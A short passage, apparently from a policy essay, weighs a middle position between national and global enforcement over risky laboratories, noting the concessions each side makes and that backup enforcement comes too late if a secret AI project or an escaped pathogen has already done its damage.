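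Under the middle position, supporters of national control have to accept that a government may not be the final judge of its own laboratories, and that foreign inspectors will sometimes enter them. Supporters of global enforcement have to accept that nobody can force the United States, China or Russia to comply, so restraint among the great powers will last only while each prefers it to the alternatives. Some individuals will also evade their national regulators before any backup enforcement begins.

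The largest concession is that backup works only after a national regulator has failed. That is soon enough if a badly run laboratory has not yet had an accident, but too late if a secret AI project has already given its owner a permanent advantage or a contagious pathogen has already escaped.
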